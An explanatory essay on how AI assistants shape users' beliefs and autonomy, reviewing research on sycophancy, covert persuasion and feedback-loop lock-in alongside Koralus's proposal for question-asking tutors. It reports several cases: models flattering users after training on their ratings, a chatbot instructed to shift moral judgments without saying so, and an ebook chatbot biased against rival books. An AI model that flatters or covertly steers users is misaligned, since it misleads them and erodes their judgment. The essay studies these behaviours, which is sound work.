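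Writing assistants can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though it doesn't strictly establish cause. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Each choice to accept a sentence could be reasonable, while the assistant's selection of sentences still determined which way the essay leaned. Koralus has much the same worry about filtered options.

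### Flattery

Even without a hidden aim, a sycophantic assistant pushes people further in the direction they were already going. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they said. OpenAI later said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

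*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 11 models from several companies. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the community had decided they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, so these figures may not describe current assistants.

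The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when participants only imagined a conflict. In those studies, it made no difference whether they believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

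These experiments measured one judgment about one quarrel, shortly after the advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that flattery can undermine people's capacity to correct themselves, but they didn't test that capacity. They also compared flattering replies only with critical ones, and had no group that received no advice, so some of the difference may come from critical models persuading people to apologise. Whether that is an improvement depends on who was at fault, which is hard to know when only one side has told the story. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues does give some evidence about how flattery works on people. The flattering models were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users had less to reason with.

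People rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on ratings will tend to make them more flattering, as OpenAI discovered. Flattery is an awkward case for Koralus because it leaves people feeling that their judgments are entirely their own.

### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments show how AI can affect people, but not how often it does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three risks in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, the user was handing over moral judgments, or the user was handing over actions that ought to express their own values. The lead authors did the study at Anthropic, using Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read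 them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude had agreed too readily with something the user already believed. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the message unchanged and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it and said the words hadn't been theirs.

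Most of these figures describe potential harm, because the researchers could see only single conversations and usually couldn't tell what the user valued or did next. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%, but no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the riskier ones received more approval than average, much as Cheng and colleagues would predict. Risky conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

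Sharma and colleagues say they measure outcomes, not capacities. They wouldn't count it as a loss if people with GPS forgot how to navigate by the stars, which is close to McCord's view of his own poor navigation. They also don't treat deference as a harm in itself. By their standard, the saver who delegated her portfolio has lost nothing if the AI invests as she would want. The Cosmos Institute worries that her capacity to direct her own finances might decline, which a study of single conversations could not detect.

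### When many people use the same models

Koralus also fears that millions of people who rely on one model to understand the world will stop noticing its mistakes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and their co-authors try to make a similar idea precise. They define lock-in as a state in which a feedback loop has made a whole population confident of something false. People learn from a language model, and the model learns from what people write. If people trust the model too much, a claim repeated back and forth between them is treated as new evidence each time. For example, if a model slightly overrates index funds, its users will write more in their favor, and the next model will be trained on more text that supports the view.

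In the paper's mathematical model, this loop and excessive trust are together enough to produce lock-in. In its simulations, the variety of beliefs shrinks before the false belief becomes fixed, so a loss of variety could be an early warning. The researchers looked for such a loss in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions. They say this partially supports their hypothesis.

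This finding is weaker evidence than the simulations might suggest. It concerns variety across a population's conversations, and doesn't show that any particular user came to believe something false or became less able to judge. People may also have started using the chatbot for different tasks when a new version came out, which could have narrowed the range of concepts without changing anybody's mind.

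## What kind of AI would leave people's judgments their own?

An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, so Koralus needs a way to tell which changes leave a judgment the user's own. He starts with an example common in introductory philosophy courses. A man thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at his watch justifies a belief about the time. Someone then asks him whether he would know the time if he looked at his watch at noon and it read twelve o'clock, but the watch was broken. Most people say no, and then they have to give up the definition. Koralus argues that the man's new view is his own, even though someone else supplied the question, because he used his own judgment to change his mind.

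He contrasts this with rhetoric, the art of changing people's views for some practical purpose without caring whether the new views are true. He thinks social media and shopping sites have already automated much of rhetoric, and he wants AI developers to automate philosophy next.

### Judgments that survive questions

The theory behind this comes from Koralus's 2023 book *Reason and Inquiry*. "Erotetic" means relating to questions. A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium if the person would still hold it, by their own standards, after considering any of an appropriate range of further questions.

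*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which Koralus co-wrote, includes a card puzzle that illustrates being out of equilibrium. In the puzzle, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In earlier data, 60% of people said it did. Sally's king seems to fit the first possibility, so they forget the second. But Sally could have a king while John has the queen and someone else has the jack. Once people consider that, most should drop their answer.

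The puzzle has a correct answer, and Koralus has proved that reasoners who follow his theory approach the usual standards of rationality if they raise enough questions. Questions about how to live may have no correct answer, and two people could both be in equilibrium while disagreeing about them.

Nobody can consider every question, and trying to would lead to paralysis. So Koralus says that people seek equilibrium only "weakly", meaning they respond to questions that come up but needn't go looking for them. A judgment can be in equilibrium even if the person has never examined it. Someone who has stocked their fridge with care can eat whatever looks good, because they would stand by the choice if they thought about it. Koralus calls an environment like this an "erotetic home". A fridge full of cake and champagne would not qualify, at least for someone who thinks they should be able to defend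 their diet.

His main example is a food-delivery app. He is in a hurry, the menu is huge, and he is about to order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. If he stopped to think about protein and delivery times, he would probably order the same thing. Then he sees a large banner showing what is most popular in his area today, worries that he is missing out, and orders that instead. The app removed no options and showed him nothing false, but it led him away from a choice he would have endorsed on reflection to one based on popularity, which on reflection he doesn't care about.

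Another customer might stand by her order after thinking it over. If she has just moved to the city, she could decide that popularity is the best evidence she has. Koralus grants that popularity reflects many people's experience, and that the app can't guarantee every restaurant is good. The designer can't tell whether the banner undermines autonomy without knowing which customers would stand by their orders.

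A deeper difficulty is that an AI could bring about equilibrium without asking any questions, because equilibrium depends on which questions a judgment would survive. Suppose the bank's savings app could predict which fund the forty-year-old saver would choose after a month's thought, and ticked that box for her. Her choice would be in equilibrium, and the app would closely resemble one of Sunstein's choice engines. Koralus could reply that the app had merely stocked her fridge well, and he does want AI to turn more of the world into an erotetic home. But she would still get no practice in choosing, which worries the Cosmos Institute.

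### A tutor for everything

This depends on which questions count as appropriate. Koralus thinks that can never be settled completely, but he gives examples of questions people may ignore. A scientist needn't rule out the possibility that an evil demon is falsifying her observations. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there is a better dinner with lovelier friends elsewhere, though she might admit it was better if she saw it.

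Communities work out these limits over time. Philosophers who disagree about free will can still agree that a paper has ignored the main problem. Koralus uses the term "inquiry complex" for the structured set of questions that a community expects a serious view to address. An inquiry complex for retirement saving might include when the saver will need the money, whether she could tolerate her savings losing a third of their value in a year, and who else depends on her.

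He wants an AI assistant to use such questions as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure that the student knows the central views and faces the central questions. The tutor's opinion affects which questions come up, but a beginner may be unable to guess that opinion, and the student is free to answer differently. The tutor tries to keep the student from parroting a view, or from holding one she could keep only by avoiding a question. An assistant of this kind would ask the saver about her brother's failing business before mentioning bond funds.

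Koralus lists eight features that the assistant would need:

| Feature | What it involves | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking equilibrium | Helping users reach judgments that survive questions, with as little effort as possible | Steering towards someone else's ends; overload |
| Individual inquiry complexes | Using questions from communities the user belongs to or wants to join | One set of criteria for everyone |
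| Privacy | Protecting deliberation even more strictly than speech | Self-censorship in private thought |
| Security | Resisting injected instructions and impersonation | Outsiders hijacking the advice |
| User ownership | Letting users control the configuration and keep the service running | Unauthorised changes; pressure from companies or governments |
| Mutual educability | Learning from users and other AI systems, with the users' permission | Isolation and outdated questions |
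| A marketplace | Competition among assistants and among inquiry complexes | Stagnation |
| Modularity | Adding new technology around a core that the user owns | Having to choose between a private system and an up-to-date one |

Koralus calls this an outline and admits that the technical and conceptual problems are significant. He doesn't discuss the risk that the marketplace could reward flattery. He wants assistants to compete partly on ease of use and on how well they suit the user's personality, and people tend to prefer assistants that flatter them.

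A second proposal, *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), focuses on people such as doctors and financial professionals who use AI advice in their field. It divides autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgments in that field, and authenticity, which requires that those judgments be based on one's own values.

To protect competence, Buijsman and colleagues want systems to warn users when the systems' outputs are likely to be wrong. For example, NarxCare, which estimates whether a patient requesting opioids might be addicted, can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so a second system could point out prescriptions from vets. Koralus, by contrast, wants an assistant so secure against tampering that users never need to second-guess it. But a system can be mistaken even if nobody has tampered with it, so the warnings would improve his design.

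Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people and machines separate jobs. In one breast-cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI checked for cancer independently, and either could refer the patient for more tests. Screening became more sensitive and more efficient, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. When consultants let a language model write the first draft of a report, the quality of their problem-solving was 23% lower than when they wrote it themselves. Koralus's tutor separates the jobs well, since the AI asks the questions and the person answers them. Buijsman and colleagues would also have people regularly do some tasks without AI. Koralus's list doesn't include this, though the saver with the perfect app would need it.

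To protect authenticity, they suggest "positive friction", such as small interruptions that make people reflect on what they are doing, and systems that adapt to each user's values. They acknowledge there is little evidence yet that either the warnings or the friction would work.

### What people have built

HAI Lab has released Inquiry Chat, an open-source first attempt at Koralus's tutor. The program, described in the lab's *The Inquiry Complex*, stores part of an inquiry complex as a graph of questions with background material. An AI takes the user through the questions by text or voice and tracks their progress towards equilibrium. The program comes with two sets of questions drawn from Mill's *On Liberty* and tools for making more from other texts. The lab gives no results from users.

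HAI Lab's *PyETR* presents a software package that calculates what Koralus's theory predicts people will conclude from a set of premises. This project has results, but they concern machines. Richardson and colleagues used the package to write 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 language models. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, were no more accurate on these problems, but their errors were somewhat more likely to be the ones the theory predicts for humans (a correlation of 0.36). That is a bad sign for AI tutors, because a tutor that falls for the same fallacy as its student is unlikely to ask the question that would expose it. The models included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, which are now old, and newer ones may do better.

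A third project is closer to the original idea. Peter Danenberg, an engineer at Google DeepMind, is working with Koralus and the philosopher Edward Harcourt on a system to supplement Oxford tutorials. According to HAI Lab, they are still investigating whether language models can take part in truth-seeking inquiry at all. So far, the lab has only described the project.

Most of the relevant prototypes Cosmos has funded are also known only from descriptions. Priori shows users the hidden choices behind an AI's answer, such as its tone and the values it assumes, and lets them adjust these. Cosmos says Priori's developer is still studying how the tool affects autonomy. Cosmos's latest list of grantees describes each project in a single sentence. PAUSE is a chatbot that resists giving final verdicts on difficult questions. The Philosophic Turn in Clinical AI is a Socratic prototype for bringing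 patients' values into medical decisions, and Viva asks users to defend their ideas aloud against standards written by experts. Indie AI, which compresses neural networks to run on personal hardware, could help with privacy and user ownership.

The best evidence on Socratic assistants comes from education. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, gave 65 secondary-school students either MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot, or a more ordinary one that used the same language model and interface. MAIKE looks for weaknesses in a student's essay, writes eight questions about them and picks one to start with, but never supplies text for the essay. MAIKE's users spent more of their time with it discussing ideas (56% against 44%), but the researchers don't claim it produced better essays. About 40% of the students improved their scores, and those who carried ideas from the conversation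 into their revisions tended to gain more.

Some of the earlier trials that Favero and colleagues review are more encouraging. In one, by Danry's team, people were better at spotting logically flawed statements when an AI gave feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. In another, students writing in a second language used evidence and counterarguments better after working with an assistant that only asked questions than after ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates. These results support Koralus's belief that questions can engage people's reasoning in a way that answers don't. But the tasks were writing school essays and spotting logical errors, and nobody had a reason to mislead the participants.

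### How to recognise a sophist

Koralus acknowledges that a sophist can ask the same questions as a philosopher. He answers that the system must really be aiming at equilibrium, and so must also be seeking the truth. In a January 2026 lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he went further and said that only the aim of the conversation distinguishes a sophist from a philosopher, not any fixed sequence of questions, so if he is right, nobody can tell them apart by reading a transcript.

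Asking the maker about the system's aim would help if the maker were honest. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot was less persuasive when participants knew it was trying to persuade them. But a company may not know what aim its training has produced, as when OpenAI unintentionally built a chatbot that flattered its users.

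Average ratings can also hide a chatbot's influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a study of 53 people who rated how immoral something was and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to make strict judges more lenient and lenient judges stricter. An auditor who looked at the average rating might have seen very little change, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

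Koralus may not need to rely so much on aims. Elsewhere in the 2025 paper he says that the key is whether a question actually helps someone seek equilibrium. Suppose a rival bank that only wants the saver's business asks her who pays her current adviser. The bank's motive is selfish, but the question is a good one, and the doubt it raises is her own. A system with the wrong aim is dangerous mainly because it will eventually stop asking such questions. An auditor could therefore look at effects instead, by having a second assistant with a different owner and different questions examine the views people reached with the first. If people often gave up those views, the first assistant had not been helping. If they kept them, that would be weaker evidence that it had helped, since some people would just have become stubborn.

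In the lecture, Koralus also asks whether "AI needs some autonomy to be able to keep ours", because nobody can seek the truth without a good deal of independence. He leaves the question open. Such autonomy is hard to reconcile with his demand that users control their assistants. If the saver can delete every question about her brother, she can turn her assistant into a flatterer, but if she can't, the assistant is overruling her.

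The two demands are compatible if the independence covers only what the assistant thinks and says, as the paper suggests when it calls for an "epistemic agent". The saver could then decide which subjects the assistant raises and when, and could dismiss it, but she couldn't make it tell her that a bad argument was good. She would have the same power over a human tutor she had hired, though hired tutors also have a reason to keep their clients happy.

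Koralus objected that personalised nudges escape public scrutiny, but his own assistant would also be "highly personalized", and outsiders could not read its private conversations. He doesn't explain how the public would monitor it. His best answer is probably that the inquiry complexes belong to communities, which could publish and debate them, as anyone can already do with the questions in Inquiry Chat. But the assistant would still choose which question to ask next and how hard to press it. It could ask three hard questions about one fund and an easy one about another, all from the published list, much as the ebook chatbot attached caveats to rival books.

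### Whose questions, and who will answer them?

Koralus would let people choose their communities, and through them the questions they consider. A saver who joins a forum of gold enthusiasts will get their inquiry complex, which may cover inflation thoroughly but omit the question of what happens if the price of gold falls. She could reach equilibrium on every question on the list and still be badly wrong. Inquiry Chat has a mild form of this problem, because it measures progress against questions drawn from a single text, and readers of Mill also need to hear from his critics. Koralus relies on competition and exchange between communities to correct such gaps. That may work for people who belong to several communities or are curious about others, but the gold enthusiasts may not be among them.

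With MAIKE, too, someone other than the student chooses the questions. The system bases them on its diagnosis of what is wrong with the student's essay, which it never reveals. The designers withheld the diagnosis so that students would do their own thinking, but this also prevents students from disputing it.

People may also refuse to answer. Chalkbeat reports on a study of low-performing students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee who could use Khanmigo, a chatbot that helps with lessons without giving away the answers. They used it on only about a third of the days they worked on the lessons, and many sent off-topic messages or tried to get the answers out of it. In a second experiment, the researchers made a chatbot appear unprompted, and students couldn't move on until they had answered correctly. A week later, when students worked without the chatbot, those who had used it did slightly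 better than those who hadn't.

The more successful design thus depended on asking questions by default and preventing students from switching them off. A school may impose such questions on a twelve-year-old, but Koralus is designing for adults who own their assistants and can turn them off.

He answers that a good assistant would ask very little and minimise the user's effort. It would say nothing about a well-stocked fridge and ask only about decisions that need the user's input. That makes it much easier to live with, but the assistant has to judge which decisions those are. If it treats the saver's retirement age as a detail of her portfolio, it will never ask her about it, and she may not notice that she had a choice.
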